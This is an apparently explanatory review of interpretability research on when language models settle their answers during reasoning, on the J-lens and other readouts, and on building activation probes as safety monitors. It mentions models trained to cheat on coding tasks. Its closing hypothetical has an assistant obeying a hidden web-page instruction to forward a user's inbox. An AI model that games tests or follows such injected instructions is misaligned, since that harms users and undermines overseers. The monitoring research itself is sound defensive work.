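Each token a model writes becomes the last position in the sequence. If the model writes out its working before the answer, the answer could settle at any of those positions.

### How long before the verdict does the preference settle?

Zhang and colleagues measured this on tasks that make Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, delay a yes-or-no verdict. In the main version, the model fills in five lines to decide whether four numbers have an even sum. The first three lines give the sum of two of the numbers, the sum of the other two, and the total. The fourth is "even" or "odd", and the fifth is the verdict.

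As before, the score difference $\delta_t$ is positive when the model favours "yes" at token *t*. Answer onset is the first token at which a simple text-matching program π can read the verdict from the reply *r*:

$$\tau_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : \pi(r_{1:t}) \text{ is defined}\}$$

With $a_t$ for the verdict that $\delta_t$ favours, $a^{*}$ for the final verdict and γ for the required margin, the commitment time and the lead are

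$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^{*},\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^{*} \text{ for all } s \in [t, \tau_{\text{onset}})\}$$

$$L = \tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$$

In the main version, the verdict appeared at token 43.1 on average and the mean lead was 17.4 tokens, so the average commitment came near token 26. The median lead was only 10 tokens, so a minority of very early commitments raises the mean. The model finishes writing the total roughly 10 tokens before the verdict.

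Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt, the answer words and the task, and later repeated all four conditions with a stricter output format.

| Condition | Correct verdicts | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead with the stricter format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a + b + c + d even? | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same task, different wording and line labels | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
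| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" as the verdict | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 84% | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The lead was positive in every condition, but its length depended heavily on the format. A lead of three or four tokens covers little more than the word "Verdict" and a colon. With the stricter format, the answer may therefore have settled only after the model wrote "even" or "odd", when the verdict merely restates the line above.

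The prompt contains all four numbers, so the model could in principle work out the answer before writing anything. A further test suggests that it does not do this for the even-or-odd question. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that treats the answer as settled at the first confident preference, provided the most recent preferences agree. The rule nearly always stopped at the first token, and it predicted the final verdict in 52% of cases, which is about chance level. On average, the model's preference switched sides more than four times per reply before settling.

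On the comparison task, the same rule also stopped almost immediately but predicted the verdict in 95% of cases. The difference may arise because a rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two sums is larger, while telling whether a sum is even requires the last digit of every number. However, a default bias toward one verdict would also score well if that verdict was much more common.

In 8 of the 10 comparisons the model got wrong, its prediction had settled on the wrong verdict an average of 19 tokens before the verdict appeared.

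Zhang and colleagues tried to change the preference by steering the state at the last position. At the highest strength, δ moved in the intended direction in 68% of cases, but the average shift was only 0.115, while the typical margin was about 2.6. The favoured verdict flipped in 1.6% of cases, and none of the written verdicts changed in a small follow-up. This is weak evidence about what controls the verdict, because the steering vector may not have changed the relevant part of the state.

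### A sudden jump in the middle of the reasoning

Reasoning models write much longer texts before they answer, often with several attempts at the problem. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used early exit to find where the answer settles in such a text. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, added the end-of-reasoning marker and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete the answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on maths, logic and science problems.

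If $X_i$ is the prompt with the first *i* sentences of reasoning and the added phrase, the step confidence is the probability of the most likely next token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$p_i = \max_v P(v \mid X_i), \qquad i^{*} = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 without any reasoning and 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93 after the first four sentences. The largest rise is 0.68, at the third sentence, so that sentence is the boundary.

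Every text has a largest rise in confidence, so this formula would give a boundary even if answers formed gradually. The evidence for a sharp change comes from gpt-oss-20b's solutions to a set of competition maths problems. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and most confidence values were close to either the starting or the final level.

Before the boundary, a model can be confident in an answer it later drops. Solutions by gpt-oss-20b with at least one such guess averaged 688 tokens, while those that went straight to the final answer averaged 306. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong guesses, so the guesses seem to depend more on the problem than on chance.

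The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Across the four sets of problems, Gemma's answer often settled after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. Words that suggest doubt, such as "wait" and "but", were about as common after the boundary as before it, so they don't show whether the answer has settled.

To find out what the later sentences contribute, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard competition problems and then asked the model for the answer.

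| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged after edits up to the boundary | Answer unchanged after edits beyond the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

When the researchers edited the early part, they removed everything after the boundary, but when they edited the later part, they left the early part intact. This made the answer more likely to survive edits to the later part. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The later sentences normally leave the answer unchanged, but the model evidently still uses them, perhaps because they often restate the result.

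Scalena and colleagues call the later part "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. They warn against concluding that it has no function, since their test measures only the answer the model gives when the reasoning stops. The added phrase could push the model to give an answer it would otherwise have kept reconsidering.

### Which answers exist before the reasoning starts?

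Scalena and colleagues left out every solution where the model was already right without reasoning, so their results cannot show how often an answer exists from the start. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept such cases in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They forced the model to answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of it, then counted how often the answer never changed. The ranges below cover four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort.

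| Task | Cases in which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Answering a multiple-choice question | 50–68% |
| Solving a maths problem with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

The paper's title describes tool choice much better than maths. The paper's main figure, that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32% of questions, is an average over these very different tasks. The study also counted differently worded search queries as the same if they were similar enough.

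A model's answer can stay the same throughout even if the model didn't settle on it at the start and then rely on it. If a model can answer an easy question correctly without reasoning, it will probably also answer correctly by working through it, so the two answers will match.

Probes on the state just before the reasoning begins give a similar ranking of tasks. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, had five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answer yes-or-no questions after thinking "step by step". They trained a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from its state at the last token before the reasoning. The table shows AUC scores, which measure how well a probe ranks "yes" cases above "no" cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

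| Question | Probe score before the reasoning, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Does this statement about history contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 |

Logical deduction had the lowest scores and was also the task where written reasoning helped most overall. Gemma-2-9B answered 65% of these questions correctly without reasoning and 90% with it. For the other three tasks, the answer can mostly be decoded before the model writes anything.

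To test whether the models use this information, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the state, which often flipped the answer. In one case, the reasoning then included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they added the direction at every token of the reply rather than at the last prompt token, where they had found it. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence the answer while the model writes, but not that the model retrieves an answer stored at that earlier position. Random directions of the same size also flipped many answers, up to about half at high strengths, though fewer than the probe's direction.

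Later reasoning can also change an early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The models could answer questions about anachronisms without any reasoning, but when the researchers inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of those answers changed in every model.

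*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports, by contrast, that models usually reached the correct answer on easy questions even when the written reasoning contained errors, but followed the reasoning on hard questions even when it was wrong. How hard a question was for the particular model accounted for nearly all the variation the study could explain. The anachronism results do not fit this pattern well, perhaps because the mistakes inserted in those experiments led directly to the wrong answer. Either way, how early an answer forms seems to be separate from how firmly the model keeps it.

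Difficulty also matters in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. They could use probes to read the final answer much earlier on MMLU, where many questions only require recall, than on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Stopping the reasoning when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the task, but they had excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, which removed many of the easy ones.

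The decision to use a tool can form even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode it before the first token of reasoning. Steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

### Arithmetic, one written step at a time

Multi-step calculations are the clearest case of answers that form while the model is writing. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) traced such calculations in nine open models. One of their problems was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the model how to write the solution as a series of equations, including "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and finally "A = 6".

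They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer to predict the variable's value, which was always a single digit. The test problems used sums that were absent from the training problems. The table shows the best accuracy at any position and layer in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Problem | Value to predict | Before the written solution | During the written solution |
|---|---|---|---|
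| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | B (one step) | 51% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | A (two steps) | 18% | 97% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | A (three steps) | 18% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | C (not needed) | 44% | 24% |

While the model was still processing the problem, probes could partly recover results that take one step, but not results that take two or three. The order of the equations does not explain this, because in "A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ?" the model could have computed each value as it came up, yet the probes recovered B only 22% of the time before the solution began.

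Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids computing values it does not need, since C never became clearly readable. This is doubtful because, before the solution began, C was almost as readable as B (48% in the same problem), which the model did need. B became fully readable only once the model was writing it out, and the written solution never mentions C.

Activation patching led to the same conclusion about where the computation takes place. Replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on whether Qwen2.5-7B later wrote "B = 5", but replacing them at the copy of that equation in the written solution changed the result. Each written step depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the necessary value.

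In single-step sums without written working, the result also becomes readable only at the equals sign. In longer calculations, the model writes down each intermediate result, and the next step can start from it. The worked examples required all of these results in writing, so the models had little need to compute any in advance. These experiments therefore do not show what the models would do if they had to answer directly.

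### The answer or just the next word?

In experiments by Kudo and colleagues, a probe could typically read a value a few tokens before the model wrote it. Such a probe might be detecting the upcoming word rather than the model's final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these possibilities in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by looking at places where the next candidate the model names is not its final answer.

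Researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several possible answers. The model's written reasoning often named a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token just before the wrong candidate's name, the researchers trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The probe for the upcoming candidate was right 97% of the time (chance was about 23%), while the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time (chance was about 19%).

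The final answer became readable only shortly before the model stated it in its conclusion. A probe recovered the answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model stated it, 39% four tokens before, and 86% at the token immediately before. A high score at that last position is weak evidence of when the model settled on its answer.

In an exploratory intervention, Han and colleagues replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This supports the distinction, because the state there controlled the next name but not the conclusion.

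Multiple-choice questions from MMLU gave the opposite result. In Qwen3-8B, the final answer was much easier to decode during the reasoning than the option the model was about to mention. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the probe was 40 points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues also found early answers on MMLU. But the puzzles and the MMLU questions involved different models and probes, and an attempt to compare them under matched conditions failed because some probes did not train properly. The contrast therefore fits the other evidence that the task matters, but doesn't prove it.

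### What a row of dots can do

The tokens between question and answer don't have to contain any reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted filler such as dots or counting numbers (1, 2, 3, ...) between the question and the word "Answer". They tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
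|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters in order helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question gave no benefit, as expected, because the causal mask stops those tokens from attending to the question. The ability to benefit from filler seems fairly recent. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which replacing a commercial model's reasoning with dots gave no improvement.

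One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). On questions like this, the logit lens showed the first number most strongly at the first few filler tokens and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

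To test whether the model uses what the filler positions contain, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored attention data at those positions with data from a different question. In DeepSeek V3, on questions that add a given number to a recalled fact, the swap raised the other question's answer from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, probably because the original question was still directly available to it.

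For sums of two facts, replacing only the 12 filler positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the shift in rank from replacing all 53. Replacing the other 41 had little effect. The filler therefore holds information that the model uses, but the sum itself still forms at the end.

Filler helps in a different way from written reasoning, because it adds positions but no layers. A result that forms at layer 40 of one position can reach later positions only from layer 41 onward, so a chain of dependent steps still has to fit into a single pass through the network. When a model writes a result down, the result re-enters at the first layer as a new token, so the next step can use every layer.

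The measurements on DeepSeek V3 fit this account. With 25 dots as filler, the intermediate values of a chain of equations appeared in the same order across layers as without filler, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues based this comparison on the overall pattern in one task, and they chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, which the logit lens detects most easily.

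## What can be concluded from activations read in the middle of a sequence?

A logit-lens reading at a middle token is biased towards the next token. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the token after "Tower" is "is", so the absence of "Paris" from the lens's top predictions at "Tower" would be weak evidence that the model had not yet retrieved the city.

The tuned lens has a stronger form of the same bias, because it is trained to match the model's next-token prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared lenses on six sets of prompts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out a known intermediate concept that neither appears in the prompt nor is the next word. In two of the sets, the researchers applied the lenses at a full stop or a newline, where the next token has little to do with the concept, and the tuned lens recovered almost nothing.

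### A lens that includes later tokens

In July 2026, the same paper introduced the J-lens, which measures how a change to a middle state affects the model's output at that position and every later one.

Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector δ to the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer ℓ and position *t*. The final-layer state at position *t*′ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

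The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian, written $D_{t,t'}$ below. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the middle state. Because of the causal mask, the matrix is zero whenever *t*′ comes before *t*.

A Jacobian from a single prompt depends on how that prompt happens to use the state. To capture what a state tends to do in general, the J-lens averages over all positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onward, and 1,000 text sequences:

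$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{texts},\; t,\; t' \ge t} D_{t,t'}$$

To read a state *h* at layer ℓ, the experimenter multiplies it by this average matrix and then applies the model's own output steps:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the output. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens. With the averaged Jacobian, a word ranks high if the state contains directions that tend to make the model write that word, next or later.

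In one example, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". The J-lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" at the word "is". It listed "safe" and "safely" when the dose was a standard 1,000 mg. None of these words is a likely continuation of "all my pain is".

The J-lens ranked the intermediate concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets of prompts, though only modestly higher than the logit lens on two of them. On questions that chain facts, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output probabilities about twice as much as erasing the corresponding direction from either other lens. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next word, as one would expect of a readout that also covers later words.

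The later effect can be specific. In another experiment, the prompt told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any such thought. When the researchers added the J-lens direction for "lightning" at the user's message, the model named lightning only at the point in its reply where it reported the thought.

### How far ahead the J-lens reaches

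The average was computed over 128-token sequences, so the lens leaves out any effect more than 127 tokens ahead. The lens also applies the same matrix at every position, so it cannot adjust if a model uses its states at newlines differently from its states in the middle of a sentence. As *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out, position matters only when someone chooses where to read or intervene.

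In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position in Qwen3-8B affects each later one. A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs linked a position to its own output or that of a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

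They then rebuilt the lens from different subsets of pairs. They compared the versions by counting the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten words.

| Pairs of positions included in the average | Combinations that showed an intermediate concept, average over six tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| The 20% with the strongest effects | 22.1 |
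| Only a position's effect on its own output | 17.1 |
| Only effects on later positions | 15.0 |

The lens kept about 91% of its score without any effects on later positions, so most of what it finds in this test doesn't depend on them. However, the score doesn't penalize the lens for showing a concept where the model isn't using it, so a higher score could partly reflect false positives. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

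*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reaches a different conclusion from the tests on Sonnet 4.5. According to the review, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens, and the rest of the J-lens's advantage comes from effects on later tokens. Anthropic's test measures how highly a concept ranks at one chosen position, while the test on Qwen3-8B counts its appearances anywhere in the prompt.

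The lists are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason, which is that the J-lens approximates everything the remaining layers do with a single linear map, and this approximation gets worse the more layers remain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open whether early layers contain such concepts in a form the lens cannot decode, so an empty list from an early layer is uninformative.

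The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may not extend to small, old models. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. If the correct answer was the next token, this agrees with the result on Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens also predicted the next word worse. But the post reports that the J-lens did worse even on the task where, according to the theory behind it, it should do better.

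### Missing words and misleading ones

The J-lens can list only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a one-token name may not appear at all.

The J-lens list can also omit information that the model is using. In one test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the passage followed a question about the next word, the model answered with an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lists for the passage. When the question was about the part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three tokens of the passage. The model needed the same grammatical information in both cases, so a monitor that relied on the word "adjective" would have missed it in the first.

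False positives also occur. In another experiment, researchers began the model's reply with a choice that went against a preference it had expressed earlier. Right after that choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, which suggests that an objection is coming, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the choice. The word may well reflect something real about the model's state, even though it did not predict the reply in those cases. Similarly, a probe can mislead when it recovers the rhyme from a newline state that has almost no effect on the rhyme.

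According to the invited review, the J-lens will probably produce "many false positives" and miss some of what matters. The review recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses to test with other methods.

Agreement between the J-lens and the logit lens is only a limited check, since both use the same output matrix. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both to look for words that the Italian model Minerva-7B represents internally but suppresses in its answer. In the layers where the J-lens works best, the J-lens found such a word on 25 prompts. The logit lens found one on 21 of these and on no others. In the early layers, only the J-lens found one on six prompts, and only the logit lens did on four, which the study interprets as noise.

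### Choosing positions by loudness

A false negative can also come from reading at the wrong token. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to decide where to apply a probe in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*. They studied gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the models chose their next move in a grid maze. Each model reasoned in writing, then answered up, down, left or right.

For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers compiled a list of 446 tokens related to direction, including translations of "left" and "right". The loudness of direction at a state *h* is the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens gives to the words on this list, $V$:

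$$\text{loudness}(h) = \log \sum_{v \in V} \text{lens}(h)_v$$

If the J-lens gives these words a total probability of 0.05 at one token and 0.0005 at another, their loudness is about −3.0 at the first token and −7.6 at the second. The calculation needs no labelled examples or probe. Dimofte and colleagues picked the layer with the highest average loudness, which was layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, and then picked the 20 loudest positions in each piece of reasoning.

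To test the choice of positions, they trained probes to predict the model's current answer, meaning the move it would give if its reasoning were cut off at that token. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In gpt-oss-20b, a linear probe trained at random positions was right 75.1% of the time at loud positions and 65.5% at random ones. A probe trained at loud positions was right 80.0% of the time at loud positions and 60.9% at random ones.

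Position affected accuracy more than layer did. At every layer tested in gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was 12 to 16 points higher at loud positions than at random ones. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, and the best layer was less than 2 points better than the one chosen by loudness. For this signal, following the usual advice to probe a middle layer would have worked about as well as choosing the layer by loudness.

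A separate comparison used one position from each sentence. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes in gpt-oss-20b.

| Position chosen in each sentence | Probe trained at random positions | Probe trained at the same kind of position |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest under the J-lens | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| Loudest under the logit lens | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Random | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Punctuation at the end | 51.8% | 58.0% |

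A probe trained at other tokens does hardly better on the final punctuation than on a random token. When the probe is trained on the punctuation itself, the score is within 3 points of the loudest token's. Punctuation therefore holds much of the information, but apparently in a different form that probes trained at other tokens miss.

The J-lens could not replace the probe. When Dimofte and colleagues took the move whose word the lens ranked highest, they were right 26.6% of the time in gpt-oss-20b and 33.2% in the Qwen model, close to the 25% expected by chance. A high loudness score shows that a state relates to direction, but not which direction. Similarly, a monitor that checks for words such as "exploit" could detect the topic of a conversation without detecting whether the model is about to help with an attack.

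Two checks make the result more convincing. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed the direction words in the reasoning and the two tokens on either side of each. It also rose with loudness when the probe predicted whether the goal lay to the left or the right, a label that comes from the maze rather than the model's answer. Loudness for words about the grid did not predict accuracy on direction, so the measure is specific to its word list.

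The evidence covers only one environment and one signal that the probes could decode well. A second signal, the contents of the grid, was hard to decode at any position, so it could not serve as a full test. The 80.0% at the 20 loudest positions also does not mean that a monitor can be trusted on every text, because every text has 20 loudest positions, even one in which the signal is never loud.

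### One preference, three dates

Even at a well-chosen position, the layer at which a preference seems to appear depends on how the activations are read. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small 24-layer Qwen model questions and pairs of contradictory documents. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict.

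On 30 questions, they dated the preference for one document over the other in three ways.

| Readout | Median layer at which the preference appears |
|---|---|
| Logit-lens margin between the first tokens of the two answers | 4.5 |
| Score from selected feedforward neurons | 11 |
| Score from attention alone | 15 |

Assefa and Cho conclude that the neurons reflect a preference that already exists in the token scores. That is possible, but a logit lens is rarely reliable at a model's fifth layer, and any two tokens differ somewhat in score. One answer might score higher only because its first token is more common. A study using a single readout could have placed the same preference in the first fifth of the network or well past the middle, depending on the readout.

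The signal may be strongest somewhere other than where the choice formed. A direction that separates the two choices reached an AUC of 0.994 on activations averaged over the answer's tokens, but did much worse at the final prompt token. The model is already writing the answer at the answer's tokens, so the near-perfect score there is weak evidence of when the choice formed.

Assefa and Cho also steered the model along this direction. Steering one way raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction had almost no effect, so this direction does affect which document the model answers from. But they steered both the last 32 prompt tokens and the start of the answer, so the experiment cannot show which of these positions mattered.

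Whether the model would mention the conflict was easiest to decode at a different position, the token just before the reply, and at layer 17 instead of layer 13. Even there, the AUC was only 0.77. A monitor for both signals would need to read both positions in the same run.

### From many tokens to one alarm

A monitor usually has to turn the states at hundreds or thousands of tokens into one score. If a probe with weights *w* gives token *i* the score $s_i = w \cdot h_i$, the most common rules for a text of *n* tokens are

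$$\text{last: } s_n \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_i s_i \qquad \text{attention: } \frac{\sum_i e^{q \cdot h_i} s_i}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot h_i}}$$

In the attention rule, *q* is a second set of weights that the monitor learns, and it determines how much each token counts. A monitor can instead read only tokens tied to the signal, such as the last word of a request when detecting harmfulness.

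Researchers cannot always tell in advance which token to read for a signal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studied versions of a model that had learned in training to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens lists at the start of the reply. They appeared most often at the word "I", when the researchers made the reply begin with it, and less often on average over the first 20 tokens of replies that the models wrote freely. Almost none of these words appeared for the original model, though the test had only 40 prompts.

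A hypothetical example shows how the rules fail in different ways. Suppose any score above 0 triggers an alarm, and two prompts are each 1,000 tokens long. The first contains a harmful request of ten tokens that score 4 each, and all its other tokens score −1. The second is harmless but contains one word that scores 4.

| Rule | Prompt with a ten-token harmful request | Harmless prompt with one suspicious word |
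|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.95, no alarm | −0.995, no alarm |
| Maximum | 4, alarm | 4, false alarm |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 4, alarm | −0.5, no alarm |

Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long text, while taking the maximum can let one odd token determine the result. Averaging over a short window avoids both errors in this case, but it would miss a harmful request whose evidence is scattered across the prompt. The last token differs from earlier ones because attention may already have gathered the relevant information there.

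In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that attention probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks raised too many false alarms on long ones. They got better results on long prompts by taking maxima at test time, or by computing attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and using the highest. Training on long prompts would have required over ten times the resources for similar results.

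Other studies support simpler rules. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum over tokens was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUC. But the researchers fitted the direction at the last token and then applied it at every token, so the loss may only show that the direction did not transfer to other tokens. Dimofte and colleagues found the same difficulty with punctuation.

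*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention probes did consistently worse than probes that averaged activations across tokens when both had to reproduce a safety classifier's verdicts. An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to classify them, and it has few harmful examples to learn from.

Some monitors instead keep a running summary of the conversation. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) processes every token in order and updates a memory of 128 numbers. It can handle more than 200,000 tokens with about 350,000 trainable parameters. A harmful request early in the conversation can therefore affect the score much later, provided the memory retains it.

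### How well do such monitors work?

The Gemini probes performed about as well as a separate language model that checks each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% in their main example, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than the language model alone, though the uncertainty was large. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

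In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler probe to detect whether a described case complies with a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The probe needs no training, because its direction is the difference between the average states for a small set of compliant cases and a small set of violations. At the last token, it reached an AUC of 0.952. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, scored 0.749, but unlike the probe, it had not received any examples from this field.

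The probe did less well on kinds of text it had not been fitted on. Its average AUC over eleven such datasets was 0.728, the same as that of a classifier that only counts words. The probe did better than the word counter on the compliance cases (0.783 versus 0.523) but worse on legal questions (0.549 versus 0.865).

Sadhu and colleagues found a more serious problem when they deleted the rule from the prompt or swapped it for another. The accuracy of the probe and of every safety model they tested stayed the same. The detectors had learned what violations usually sound like and did not check the case against the rule, so an AUC of 0.952 does not show that a detector is applying the rule.

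Alarm thresholds transferred to new fields even less well than the probe's direction did. Keeping one threshold across different fields raised the false-positive rate to between 77% and 94%. A probe can still rank cases fairly well in a new field even when its alarm gives too many false positives to be useful.

### Testing a monitor that reads too early

These results suggest checking four things before trusting a mid-sequence reading: what could be determined from the text so far, which token position gives the most accurate readings on new data, whether the words alone would predict as well, and whether the model uses the activations being read. A hypothetical monitor illustrates these checks.

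An assistant summarises web pages and can send emails. Its prompt contains the user's request, then the page, then the post-instruction tokens. Some pages contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, and the assistant sometimes obeys. A developer wants to predict when it will, and knows that a request's harmfulness can often be read from the activations at its last word. The developer therefore applies a linear probe to the activations at the end of the user's request. On 1,000 test runs, half of which end in obedience, the probe predicts the outcome correctly 70% of the time.

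At the end of the request, the model has not yet processed the page, so the probe must give a request the same score whether the page that follows is safe or malicious. The probe's 70% accuracy must therefore come from differences between the requests. Of the 500 runs in which the model obeyed, 350 began with a shopping request, compared with 150 of the other 500. Guessing "obeys" for every shopping request and "does not obey" for every other request is right 700 times out of 1,000.

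The developer therefore builds a better test set, in which every request appears twice, each time with a page that contains a hidden instruction. The assistant obeys one of the two instructions and ignores the other, so neither the request nor the presence of an instruction indicates whether the assistant will obey.

To find which position works best on new data, the developer trains a probe at each candidate position, picks the best layer for each on a second set of runs, and measures accuracy on a third. Both runs of a pair stay in the same set. Without the third set, the best of several hundred combinations of layer and position would look good partly by luck. If there are too many positions to test, the developer could use loudness to narrow them down, provided a suitable word list exists.

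**Would the words alone do as well?** For comparison, the developer trains a text classifier on the words available at each position.

| Reading | Probe on activations | Text classifier on the same words |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | 50% | 50% |
| End of the page | 64% | 63% |
| Highest ten-token average within the page | 66% | 63% |
| Final prompt token | 85% | 63% |

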